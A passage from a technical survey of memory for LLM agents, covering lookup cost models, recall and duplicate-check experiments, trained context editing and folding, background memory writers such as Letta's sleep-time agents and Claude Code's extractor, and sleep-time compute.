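Their cost model compares the time for lookups with the time for reasoning. Let *r* be the time the model needs for one step, *c* the time for one lookup and *f* the number of lookups per step. A step then takes *r* + *f*·*c* in total. If memory may use at most a share *β* of that total, then

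*f*·*c* ≤ *β*·(*r* + *f*·*c*)

Collecting the terms with *f* gives *f*·*c*·(1 − *β*) ≤ *β*·*r*, so the largest affordable number of lookups per step is

*f*_max = [*β* / (1 − *β*)] · (*r* / *c*)

With a budget of 10% and steps of one second, the first factor is 1/9, and memory may take about 111 milliseconds per step. The result depends on where the store and the embedding model run:

| Store | Embedding model | Time per lookup | Affordable lookups per step |
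|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | On the same machine | 0.117 ms | 953 |
| In the agent's process | Over the network | 202 ms | 0.55 |
| Over the network | Over the network | 312 ms | 0.36 |

Moving only the store is not enough, because a request to a remote embedding service still takes 200 to 400 milliseconds. In the fastest setup, a small embedding model runs on the same machine and takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

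Khan develops vxdb, the in-process store used in these measurements, but the argument depends on avoiding the network, not on using vxdb. The researchers also ran Qdrant, an ordinary database server, on the same machine, and it answered in 0.35 milliseconds. With the local embedding model, that would still allow about 290 lookups per step.

The formula fits lookups that the harness makes. When the main agent decides to search, it usually makes a model call to write the query, and *c* doesn't include that call. If the call takes one second, an agent on the same 10% budget can search once every nine steps with the fastest setup and once every twelve with the slowest, so the speed of the store has little effect on how often the agent can search.

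### A recall test with a very short window

Khan and Lipizzi first tested whether agents use a memory at all. In a six-turn conversation about planning a trip, the user states five lasting constraints, such as being vegetarian, during the first three turns. In the last turn, the user asks the agent to list them. The harness shows the agent only the last four messages, so by then the agent can no longer see the constraints. They ran four OpenAI models through the conversation five times under each condition.

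The table gives the average number of constraints recalled, out of five:

| Model | No memory | Restates the facts in every reply | Memory tools | Memory tools, duplicates blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| gpt-5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| gpt-5.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The zeros are expected, because the agent cannot list constraints it can no longer see. Warning the agent that older messages would disappear did not help when it had no instruction or tool for dealing with the problem. The restating agents ended every reply with a line repeating all constraints so far, which kept them in the visible messages. This method needs no separate memory store and got a perfect score in all twenty runs.

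The agents with memory tools did worse even though their stores kept all 244 notes they wrote. An agent that could see only four messages could not tell what it had already saved, so it saved the same constraint again in different words, up to four times. The stores grew to between 7 and 17 notes. When the user asked for the list of constraints, each agent searched once, and the search tool returned at most eight notes. Duplicates took up two to five of those eight places and pushed other constraints out. All eighteen misses came from stores with more than ten notes.

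The researchers then changed only how the store accepted notes. Before each save, the harness looked up the most similar existing note and silently dropped the new one if the similarity reached 0.70. They chose this threshold from the logs of the earlier runs, in which notes about different constraints never scored above 0.496. The check blocked 109 duplicates and rejected nothing new, and recall was perfect in 18 of 20 runs. In one of the remaining runs, the agent never tried to save one of the constraints. In the other, "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian" scored below the threshold, so both were saved, and the store again held more notes than the eight places could fit.

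This confirms the diagnosis for one short conversation. A search that returned twenty notes would have retrieved every note in any of the experiment's stores, but Khan and Lipizzi did not vary the number of notes returned. They also did not test having the harness always keep a short list in the prompt, which would be the obvious solution for five facts.

In all of these runs, the agent's final list contained every constraint that its search had returned. The agents that Mishra and Mishra tested ignored many of the values they retrieved, probably because they had to apply facts in a task instead of listing them, and better retrieval barely changed how often this happened.

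Restating facts costs more as the conversation grows. On the one model where the researchers could isolate the cost, each fact added about eight tokens to every reply, and output tokens cost six to eight times as much as input tokens. Memory tools cost an extra model call for each save or search, which mostly means rereading the visible messages at the cheaper input price. After six turns, the two methods cost about the same. Khan and Lipizzi then added 21 turns of small talk before the final question and compared the bills with that of an agent without memory:

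| After 25 turns | Constraints recalled | Cost relative to no memory |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the facts in every reply | 5 of 5 in all runs | 1.23 to 1.58 times |
| Memory tools, duplicates blocked | 5 of 5 in all runs | 1.00 to 1.26 times |

The memory tools became cheaper by turn 12 on every model. The comparison favours the tools in one respect, because rereading four messages costs very little. An agent with 200,000 tokens in its window would reread all of them with every memory call, though mostly at the cached price. A language model graded the answers, and a stricter keyword check gave 4 of 5 in two of the runs with memory tools.

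### Checking for duplicate actions

An agent that searches once per conversation would score the same with a slow store as with a fast one. To test speed itself, Khan and Lipizzi used a task with frequent lookups, in which a model goes through 24 security alerts in four turns of six. Half of the alerts are reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The model sees only the last four exchanges and decides whether to investigate each alert or skip it as a duplicate. Before any investigation runs, the harness checks the store for an earlier investigation of the same incident.

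The researchers added a fixed delay to each lookup and limited lookups to a total of 100 milliseconds per turn. If the next lookup would not fit in the remaining time, the investigation went ahead without being checked.

| Added delay per lookup | Lookups that fit, per run | Redundant investigations, gpt-5-nano | Redundant investigations, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 of 12 | 0.0 of 12 |
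| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the speed of the store causes the difference in outcomes. This is true within the experiment, but much of the result follows from the time limit. Slow lookups return the same answers as fast ones, but a 110-millisecond lookup can never finish within 100 milliseconds, so the check never runs in the last row. How much damage this does depends on the models, which recognised only about five of the twelve duplicates on their own. Whenever the check could run, it caught the rest, and it never blocked a new investigation.

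The experiment's limit of 100 milliseconds per turn is also stricter than the same paper's formula, which allows 111 milliseconds per step at a 10% budget. If each of the six alerts takes a one-second model call, the formula would allow about 670 milliseconds per turn, enough for six 110-millisecond lookups. When the researchers raised the limit to 500 milliseconds, redundant investigations by gpt-5-nano fell from 7.2 to 1.6. A 110-millisecond store is therefore slow but still usable for this task if the designer accepts about half a second of waiting per turn.

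A much simpler variant did almost as well. The harness put the contents of the store into the prompt at the start of each turn and made no further checks. This left 0.6 and 0.4 redundant investigations on average, statistically no different from the fast check at every step. All of the errors came from a single set of alerts, probably because a duplicate followed its original within the same turn. Khan and Lipizzi sensibly conclude that retrievals are too far apart if a mistake can arise between them.

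The task also makes matching easy. The harness compares short, fixed-format lines that give the host and alert type, so duplicates are nearly identical strings and an exact comparison would have worked. Embeddings of the alerts' original wording were misleading. Two different incidents described with the same template reached a similarity of 0.94, while two descriptions of the same incident typically reached 0.58.

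### Being able to look and always looking

The agent can choose whether to consult its memory in the trip conversation, but the harness always checks it in the alert task. This difference matters more than the speed of the store. When Khan and Lipizzi later repeated the recall test, gpt-5-nano did worse because in some runs it saved the constraints and then never searched for them, which a faster store would not have fixed. A check in the harness runs whether or not the model searches, and it requires no extra model call.

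However, the programmer has to know in advance what to check. "Has the agent already done this?" is useful before almost any action, but it is much harder to write a fixed question that would find a note about a nightly job when a report has zero rows.

Khan and Lipizzi connect this distinction with Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 proposal that an external object can be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers give the example of Otto, who relies on a notebook in place of his memory. He always has it with him, finds entries easily and trusts what he reads. Khan and Lipizzi interpret the first two conditions as a requirement for speed. On this view, a store that answers in a fraction of a step could count as the agent's working memory if the harness consults it at every step and acts on the answer. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected to the 1998 proposal because, they argued, a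 close connection does not make one thing part of another. However quickly Otto opens his notebook, it may still be only a source of information outside his mind. In reply, Khan and Lipizzi claim only that the store does the same job as the context window, which researchers already call working memory, and their measurements do not depend on which side is right.

### Training an agent to edit its own context

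These agents manage their memory because their prompt tells them to. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that two leading models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, did this unreliably. When given a tool for deleting old material from their context, they often ignored it, called it repeatedly, or lost track of the task after using it. The researchers therefore trained a model to edit its context while doing the task.

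In Memory-as-Action, each record in the context window (an action and its result) has an identifier. The model can call a tool with a list of identifiers to delete and a note to keep in their place. With *H*ₜ for the records in the window at step *t* and *I* for the identifiers on the list, the window becomes

*H*ₜ₊₁ = { *z*ᵢ in *H*ₜ : idᵢ not in *I* } ⊕ (*a*ₜ, status, new id)

Here *z*ᵢ is a record, and *a*ₜ is the call, including the note. The call stays in the window as its own record, so the model can delete it later. In one example, the model is finding out which of two composers published first. It deletes five search records and keeps a note with the relevant dates and what it still has to verify.

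In the first of two training stages, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced examples with the help of reminders from the harness, which suggested an edit once the context reached 8,000 tokens and required one above 16,000. The researchers kept 930 successful runs, removed the reminders and trained smaller models to imitate the runs.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a reward. The method here, a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts:

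*A*(*τ*) = (*R*(*τ*) − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + *ε*)

*R*(*τ*) is the reward of attempt *τ*, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage *A*(*τ*) is positive and less likely if negative. A correct final answer received a reward of 1. An attempt that exceeded 20,000 tokens of context or 40 steps received −0.1, and any other failure received 0.

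Deleting text complicates this training because standard methods assume that the context only grows. They would train an action taken after a deletion as if the model could still see the deleted text. Zhang and colleagues solve this by splitting each attempt into segments at every edit, so that each segment starts with the context the model had at that point. All segments of an attempt receive the same advantage, so a harmful deletion in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a useful one.

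The main test combines two to eight independent research questions in one task. During training, the model never had more than three. Apart from Qwen3-235B, all agents in this table use Qwen2.5-14B:

| Agent | Average accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, keeps everything | 53.1% | 167,000 |
| Search-R1 (same training, no editing) | 51.4% | 193,000 |
| Memory-as-Action, imitation only | 55.3% | 94,000 |
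| Memory-as-Action, with reinforcement learning | 59.1% | 82,000 |
| The same, but editing every five turns | 58.2% | 70,000 |

Editing clearly helped on these tasks, and it more than halved the number of tokens compared with the same training without editing. On single questions, where the context stays shorter, accuracy was nearly the same with editing (53.7%) as without it (53.5%).

The last row is the most informative about who should decide when to edit. A fixed schedule achieved nearly the same accuracy with fewer tokens. The learned timing did better on tasks with eight questions (54.3% against 51.6%) and slightly worse on tasks with two (66.0% against 67.2%). With 200 tasks at each level, differences this small could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from regularly replacing old material with a note, and little from the agent's choice of when to do it.

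Deletions in Memory-as-Action are permanent, and the model may delete the evidence against its own mistake. In one failed run, the search results showed two works with nearly the same title, one by a novelist and one by a journalist. The model wrote in its note that the journalist was the right author and deleted six records, which left its guess in the context as a fact.

*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) describes a reversible alternative that needs no training. The agent can replace any tool result with a short note, while the harness archives the original and returns it on request. The agent cannot edit user messages this way. When the context reaches about 40,000 tokens, the harness reminds the agent to consider tidying it.

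Franke compared one run with this method and one without it on the same debugging task, followed by an unrelated programming task. Both agents used GLM-5.3-Flash and passed the main test. The tidying agent read 23.0 million input tokens, against 45.8 million for the other, and its estimated cost was between $1.28 and $1.44, against $4.38. At the stated prices, these costs imply that the cache supplied about 70% of the input in the run with the full history and over 90% in the tidying run, so better caching accounts for part of the saving. The tidying agent took 17% longer. In a second pair of runs, which built an application, the method saved nothing. Franke points out that the agents had reminders, so the experiment does not show that a model would notice by itself that its context needs tidying.

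### Folding finished subtasks

Context-Folding removes material from the agent's context when a subtask ends. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent two tools. The agent calls *branch* to start a subtask, such as finding the function that causes an error, and can still see the whole earlier context while it works. When it has finished, it calls *return* with a short message about the outcome. The harness then removes all the steps in between and keeps only the message.

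Folding works well with the prompt cache because it always removes the most recent part of the context and keeps the cache for everything before the branch. Memory-as-Action often deletes records from the middle of the context, which loses the cache from that point on.

A reward for the final result alone did not teach the agent to fold well. It did long searches in the main thread, or continued with the next subtask inside an old branch. Sun and colleagues therefore added penalties *Q* for individual parts of an attempt:

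- −1 for text in the main thread once that thread exceeds half of the context limit, except in steps that start a branch.
- −0.2 for all text in a branch if another model, GPT-5-nano, judges that the agent went beyond the subtask.
- −1 for a failed tool call.

The advantage of each token then becomes

*A* = [clip(*R* + *Q*, 0, 1) − mean(*R*)] / std(*R*)

where *R* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. Because of the clipping, the penalties have no effect on failed attempts, whose reward is already 0. They only withhold credit within successful ones. A success still reinforces the useful steps but not, for instance, a long search in the main thread.

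The tests used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions, and SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. All agents in the table use the same model with 36 billion parameters, Seed-OSS-36B:

| Agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 327,000 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Full history, trained | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
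| Summarises when full, trained | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, untrained | 32,000 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, trained on results only | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, trained with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Folding did worse than keeping the full history without training, but after training it did better on the research questions, with a context window a tenth the size. On the software problems, it solved only three more tasks out of 500 than the full history did, so the gain there is a shorter context rather than higher accuracy. The trained folding agent also made nearly twice as many tool calls as the trained full-history agent, and this extra work may explain some of its advantage on the research questions.

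The penalties changed how the agent used its context. On the research questions, training on results alone lengthened the main thread from about 12,000 tokens to 22,000. With the penalties, it shrank to about 8,000, while the agent processed over 100,000 tokens in total. The skill also carried over to longer tasks. When given 50 questions at once, the agent opened 33 branches on average, although it had trained with at most ten.

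Later work changes the training and the tools. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that a summary changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so the situations it has to learn from shift as its summaries change during training. To keep training stable, they calculate separate training signals for summaries and for other actions. *ContextPilot* (2026) adds tools for planning, for long-term memory and for moving text out of the context without discarding it.

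### Training only the writing of memories

Both of these methods evaluate a memory by whether the agent completes its present task. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu et al., 2025) instead evaluates it by whether it helps to answer questions later. Its model reads a long text in pieces and can insert, update or delete notes after each piece, but never does the user's task. Of the three functions introduced earlier, training changes only the writing function *F* and the consolidating function *E*. The retrieval function *R* is a fixed BM25 search, and a different model, also fixed, answers the questions.

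The store has three parts: a summary of at most 512 tokens that is always in the prompt, a list of facts, and a list of events with their times. The reward for the notes written after piece *t* is

*r*ₜ = *r*₁ + *r*₂,ₜ + *β*·*r*₃ + *γ*·*r*₄,ₜ

The first term, *r*₁, is the score on the questions after the whole text. The second is the share of memory operations that ran without an error. The third rewards short memories and equals 1 minus the ratio of memory length to text length. For the fourth, a language model judges whether each note suits the part of the store it went into. The default weights are 0.05 for *β*, which is unrelated to the time budget above, and 0.1 for *γ*.

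In the following comparison, Qwen3-32B answered the questions, and the scores are averages over several datasets on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the answering model receives | Score | Stored tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.588 | 10,800 |
| Two passages found in the original text | 0.567 | 11,300 |
| Notes by Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.389 | 3,900 |
| Notes by gpt-4.1-mini, untrained | 0.517 | 4,800 |
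| Notes by Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.642 | 7,900 |

Before training, the small model's notes were much worse than the original text. After training, they were better than both the original text and the notes of a stronger model without the training. The small model learned in part to write more, storing twice as much as before, or nearly three-quarters of the length of the original. When Wang and colleagues increased the reward for short memories to *β* = 0.2, the notes shrank to 4,700 tokens and the score fell to 0.525. Removing the judge of individual notes also lowered the score, to 0.543.

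The model trained on texts of up to 30,000 tokens but still worked on texts of more than 400,000. On MemoryAgentBench, a separate benchmark with such long texts, it scored 0.592, compared with 0.502 for searching the original text. Searching the original text did better on long conversations between a user and an assistant, which come closest to an agent's history, scoring 0.581 compared with 0.520 for the model's notes.

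If the memory writer is separate from the main agent, the same trained writer can in principle serve any main agent. Later systems train a memory model alongside a main agent that stays unchanged. The disadvantage is that the reward reflects only the training questions. Most of these are directly about something in the text, so the model gets little reward for keeping a remark that becomes important only when a test fails a month later.

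### Knowing that something is missing

Having the main agent start each lookup assumes that it can recognize when it is missing information. Many of the favourable results come from tests in which the prompt indicates this. MemGPT's test questions mention an earlier conversation, and the trip conversation ends with a request to list what the user said.

The alert task gives no such sign. A model that mistakes a reworded alert for a new one has no apparent reason to search its memory. Similarly, an agent that sees zero rows and concludes that the query is wrong starts fixing the query. A tool for searching old notes helps only if the agent doubts its conclusion.

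An agent that suspects it is missing something may still fail to find it. In the lily example from *Keep It InMind*, even a search for anything about the user that could make lilies dangerous misses the note about the cat.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Only When Needed*, try to train agents to recognise such gaps. In their system, ProactAgent, a memory search is an action like any other. Whenever the agent searches during training, the researchers return to the same point and let it continue without the search. They then compare the two continuations:

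*Δ* = (*R*_search − *R*_none) + *λ*·(*T*_none − *T*_search) / *T*_none

*R* is the reward from the task, *T* is the number of steps, and *λ* sets how much a shorter run counts. The search receives a bonus if *Δ* is positive and an equal penalty if *Δ* is negative. The agent therefore learns to search when doing so improves the result or saves steps.

With Qwen2.5-7B, ProactAgent completed 73.5% of tasks in SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative tested. On household tasks in AlfWorld, the figures were 71.3% and 68.7%. ProactAgent also organises its memories differently from the alternatives, so the paired comparisons explain only part of the difference.

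Cai and colleagues compare continuations only at points where the agent has already chosen to search. These comparisons work well for teaching the agent to skip useless searches, but they give no direct signal about searches it should have made and didn't. If the agent spends an hour rewriting a correct query without looking at its notes, there is no second continuation to compare.

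## Writing and tidying memory in the background

An agent that manages its own memory has to write notes as well as search them while it works on its task. Each save takes a tool call that the user waits for, and the model has to choose between memory tools and the tools it needs for the task. The notes can also become untidy, as with the duplicates in Khan and Lipizzi's recall test.

A background writer takes over some or all of this work. It is a separate series of model calls that reads what the main agent has done and updates the memory store, while the main agent continues or after it has finished. The user does not wait for it, so it has time to reread and reorganise older notes. The drawbacks are that notes arrive later and that two writers can change the same store.

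### Letta's two agents

Letta, the company behind MemGPT, moved to this design in April 2025. According to its announcement, *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), memory operations could slow MemGPT's replies, and handling them alongside ordinary tools could make the agent less reliable. MemGPT also added to its notes piece by piece, so they tended to become disorganised.

The new design splits the agent in two. The main agent, which Letta calls the primary agent, talks to the user, calls tools and can search old messages and archived notes. It no longer has the tools for editing its core memory, the notes that are always in its prompt. The second agent, called the sleep-time agent, has those tools instead.

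Core memory consists of blocks, which are labelled sections of the context window with a maximum length. Letta's *Sleep-time agents*, a documentation page from June 2026 that still calls the feature experimental, describes how the two agents share the blocks:

1. The main agent works for a set number of steps, by default five.
2. The harness passes the new messages to the sleep-time agent.
3. The sleep-time agent rewrites the shared blocks in the background.
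4. The main agent reads whatever the blocks contain at that moment, even if the sleep-time agent has not finished.

Suppose the agent with the failing test discovers the nightly wipe at step 12. After step 15, the sleep-time agent receives the latest messages and can add a line about the wipe to a block. Every later prompt then includes that line without a search. The block's maximum length limits how many such lines it can hold.

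Letta advises running the sleep-time agent every five or ten steps, because more frequent runs use many tokens and bring diminishing returns. Each rewrite of the blocks also invalidates the prompt cache, because the blocks come before the conversation in the prompt, as in MemGPT. In the earlier example of a 200,000-token conversation, ten rewrites would cost about $20, plus the cost of the sleep-time agent's own tokens.

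Letta recommended giving the sleep-time agent a stronger and slower model than the main agent, for instance GPT-4.1 for the sleep-time agent and GPT-4o-mini for the main agent, because nobody waits for the sleep-time agent. In Mishra and Mishra's pilot, a small model missed facts that hand-written rules had caught, which supports using a stronger model to write memory.

Letta has since changed the design so that background agents are no longer the only ones that write memory. Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, the documentation as of December 2026, describes a memory made of files under Git, a version control system that records every change. The main agent can edit these files itself when it learns something lasting or when the user types a command telling it to remember something. Background agents still review recent conversations and consolidate the notes, a process Letta now calls dreaming.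 The user chooses whether dreaming starts after a set number of steps or when the harness compacts the context.

### Reasoning before the question arrives

A background model can also draw conclusions from stored material before anyone asks about it. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested this idea in the research behind Letta's sleep-time agents. Normally, a model receives a context *c* (such as a set of documents) together with a question *q*, and reasons its way to an answer *a*:

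*T*_B(*q*, *c*) → *a*

*T* is the reasoning after the question arrives, known as test-time compute, and *B* is its budget. With sleep-time compute, the model first works on the context alone and rewrites it as *c*′. It then answers the question from *c*′ with a much smaller budget *b*:

*S*(*c*) → *c*′

*T*_b(*q*, *c*′) → *a*

In the experiments, *S* is a prompt that tells the model to rewrite a block of notes repeatedly, adding any inference that might help later.

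Lin and colleagues built their tests by splitting mathematics problems into a context and a question. In one problem from the AIME, an American school competition, the context says that Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack of *n*, and that whoever takes the last token wins. The question asks for how many *n* up to 2024 Bob can force a win. A model that sees only the rules can already work out that Bob wins when *n* leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by five, so it only has to count those values once the question arrives.

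The researchers tested the reasoning models o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 7,500 easier word problems from GSM-Symbolic. They varied how much each model could reason after seeing the question. When that reasoning was tightly limited, preparation let the models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the test-time tokens, although o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on AIME, but only up to a point. Five parallel sets of notes generally worked better than ten.

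The fivefold saving excludes the tokens used for preparation, and it comes from settings where the models had little opportunity to think. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could reason at length about the word problems, they did slightly better without preparation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the prepared notes contained distracting material, whereas a model that starts with the question can focus on what is relevant to it. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the saving may differ for current models.

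The method depends on guessing what someone will ask. The researchers used another model, Llama 2 70B, to calculate how probable each question was given its context, and sorted the word problems into five groups by this probability. Preparation helped more when the questions were more predictable.

In another test, closer to an agent's work, the agent had to add features to real software projects. Before the task, it could explore the project and read related earlier changes. At low budgets, this preparation saved up to about a third of the test-time tokens. At high budgets, the agent did better without preparation, apparently because the prepared agent edited more files than necessary. The score only compared the list of files the agent changed with the list human programmers had changed, so it does not measure whether the new features worked.

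### When preparation pays for itself

Preparation costs the same whether one question follows or a hundred. Let *P* be the number of tokens spent on it, *N* the number of questions about the same context, and *w* the price of a token generated while the user waits, relative to one generated in the background. The total cost is *N*·*w*·*B* without preparation and *P* + *N*·*w*·*b* with it, so preparation is cheaper when

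*N* > *P* / [*w*·(*B* − *b*)]

With invented values of 24,000 tokens for preparation, 1,000 tokens per question without it and 200 with it, the result depends heavily on *w*:

| | *w* = 10 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions needed to break even | 3 | 30 |
| Cost of ten questions without preparation | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of ten questions with preparation | 44,000 | 26,000 |

Lin and colleagues set *w* to 10 because serving a model for fast replies can cost roughly ten times as much. On that assumption, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context, compared with their single-question baseline. For a customer who pays the same price for all tokens, *w* is 1. In the invented example, that customer would pay more than twice as much for ten questions but would get each answer sooner.

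The break-even point also rises when questions are hard to predict. If the notes help with only a quarter of the questions, the break-even point in the first column rises from 3 questions to 12. It is hard to predict which notes a coding agent will need, because its next task may concern any part of the project. For example, working out the consequences of a nightly database wipe is worthwhile only if later tasks involve that database.

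### What a nightly phase adds

In *Memory Beyond Recall*, Fei, Song and colleagues (2026) later measured how background work affects memory itself. They built a system called DCPM, which has a daytime writer and a nightly phase, and tested it with and without the nightly phase.

The daytime writer runs when the user or the application asks to save something. It first stores the original text so that it isn't lost if a later step goes wrong. A language model then extracts facts and compares each with the five most similar items in the store. The model can add the new fact, extend an existing one or mark an existing one as superseded. DCPM keeps superseded facts and links them to their replacements. In one test history, a user's attitude to group fitness classes changed repeatedly over seven months, and the system could recover the whole sequence of changes.

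The nightly phase looks for patterns in these facts:

1. Ordinary code selects facts that do not yet support any pattern and groups them by similarity, without calling a language model.
2. A language model examines each group and writes schemas, which describe a habit in one area of the user's life, and intentions, which describe something the user may soon have to deal with.
3. The system looks for schemas from different areas that describe similar behaviour, and a language model writes a more general "core schema" for them.

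For the third step, a language model first describes the behaviour behind each schema *s* in abstract terms, such as persisting with something because of what it has already cost. DCPM then computes one embedding of this description, *E*_beh(*s*), and one of the original schema, *E*_sem(*s*). It links two schemas if

cos( *E*_beh(*s*ᵢ), *E*_beh(*s*ⱼ) ) > 0.72 and cos( *E*_sem(*s*ᵢ), *E*_sem(*s*ⱼ) ) < 0.40

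The first condition requires similar behaviour and the second requires different subject matter. An ordinary vector search would miss such a pair.

The table gives accuracy in percent. LongMemEval mostly tests whether a system can find facts in past conversations. PersonaMem tests facts and stated preferences, and PersonaMem-v2 tests preferences that the user never stated.

| Benchmark | Model | Daytime writer only | With nightly phase | Whole history in the prompt |
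|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.73 | 85.17 | 88.43 |
| LongMemEval | Kimi 2.5 | 85.81 | 86.14 | 80.61 |
| PersonaMem | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.15 | 70.46 | 72.07 |
| PersonaMem | Kimi 2.5 | 74.32 | 76.73 | 77.59 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.85 | 49.36 | 50.82 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Kimi 2.5 | 54.10 | 59.30 | 58.46 |

The nightly phase made almost no difference to finding facts, with a gain on LongMemEval of about two questions out of 500. It added 2.5 and 5.2 points on unstated preferences, as Fei and colleagues had predicted. Most of the larger gain came from the core schemas. Removing them lowered accuracy with Kimi 2.5 by 4.1 points, and removing the other schemas and the intentions as well lowered it by only another 1.1.

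The nightly phase helped most on PersonaMem-v2, but this result calls for some caution because the researchers chose the two thresholds using a separate part of that benchmark. Putting the whole history in the prompt also did better than the full system in four of the six comparisons, and on the two PersonaMem benchmarks that history is only 32,000 tokens long. The experiment measures the effect of the extra inferences but doesn't test whether making them at night matters. The same inferences might help just as much if the system made them during the conversation, though that would add a delay.

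Users may also not want such inferences made about them. DCPM derived a general theory of how one user thinks good outcomes come about from that person's remarks about wellness, gardening and teaching. Fei and colleagues recommend leaving core schemas off for new users until they consent, although core schemas were the part of the nightly phase that helped most.

### Claude Code's background writers

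Anthropic's guide to memory in Claude Code, as of November 2026, describes a main agent that writes notes as it works. The agent saves facts about the user, feedback on its work, project background that the code does not show, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. Each note has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists them. A new session loads the index only up to a fixed length, so the harness checks the index's length whenever the agent changes it. The harness reminds the agent to shorten the index if it is close to the limit, and returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it if it is over.

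In spring 2026, outside readers of Claude Code's source code described two more memory writers: an extractor that runs after a turn and a consolidator that works across sessions. Neither appears in Anthropic's guide. The most detailed account, *Memory Hierarchy*, covers version 2.1.88, while the November guide refers to version 2.1.309, so both writers may have changed or been removed since.

In version 2.1.88, the extractor started when the main agent finished a turn with a message to the user. The harness copied the conversation and added an instruction to save anything worth keeping. The copy began with exactly the same text and shared the main agent's prompt cache, so the extractor could read the history at the low price for cached tokens.

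The extractor could read any file and run read-only commands, but it could write only in the memory directory, and it had at most five steps. *读 Claude Code 源码* ("Reading Claude Code's source code"), a blog post from April 2026, quotes the extractor's instructions. They list the existing notes, to prevent duplicates, and advise reading all the necessary files in one step and writing in the next. They also forbid checking the conversation's claims against the code. This kept the extractor quick, but if the main agent ended with a wrong explanation for the missing rows, the extractor could not detect the error.

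To avoid duplicate notes, the harness first checked whether the main agent had saved a note since the last extraction. If it had, the harness skipped that part of the conversation. According to a comment in the source code, a second pass would be redundant because the main agent already has full instructions for saving notes. But the second pass is redundant only if the main agent saved everything important. If the main agent recorded the user's preference for short answers but left out the nightly wipe, the extractor would not record the wipe either.

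If a new turn ended while an extraction was still running, the harness kept only the latest state of the conversation. When that extraction finished, the harness ran one more to cover all the messages that had arrived in the meantime.

The consolidator, called auto-dream, merged and corrected notes from several sessions. It started only if at least 24 hours had passed since the last consolidation, at least five other sessions had been active in that time, and no other consolidation was running. The harness checked these conditions in that order because reading one file's date takes less work than scanning a directory of sessions. A user could start a consolidation by hand, but the automatic version was off by default, according to *Memory Hierarchy*.

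The consolidator worked under the same restrictions on tools as the extractor and followed four stages:

1. Read the index and skim the existing notes.
2. Look for new information, first in daily logs, then in notes that contradict the current code, and last in the records of past sessions.
3. Merge new information into existing notes, delete facts that have proved wrong, and replace expressions such as "yesterday" with dates.
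4. Shorten the index and remove entries that are out of date.

The session records can be very large, so the consolidator's instructions were to search them for specific words instead of reading them through. This meant it could find only what it already had some reason to look for.

Anthropic's description of what the main agent should save has also changed. The June 2026 version of its guide, *How Claude remembers your project*, listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the things Claude saves. The November version excludes both if Claude can derive them from the code. The instructions quoted in April already contained this exclusion, so Anthropic may have corrected the guide without changing the program. Under this rule, the agent should not save a note about the nightly wipe if the job's schedule is in the project's own files, but the note counts as project background if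 the job runs on a server that doesn't appear in the project's code.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a different consolidator for Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents on its own platform. The consolidator is in research preview as of November 2026. A developer submits a memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions, and a model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The process creates a new store and leaves the original unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Anthropic charges its standard token prices for this work, which corresponds to *w* = 1 in the calculation above.

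### Writing during the conversation or after it

LangMem lets developers choose when to write. LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications* compares the two options:

| | During the conversation | In the background |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for the user | Higher | None |
| New memory available | Immediately | Later |
| Suited to | Critical facts | Patterns and summaries |

If a background writer starts after every message, it may process half-finished thoughts. Suppose a user tells the agent to move the tests to a new database, then withdraws the instruction two messages later. A writer that runs in between will store a decision that the user is about to reverse. Fei and colleagues observed a similar error in DCPM, which sometimes treated a passing state as a lasting change of mind.

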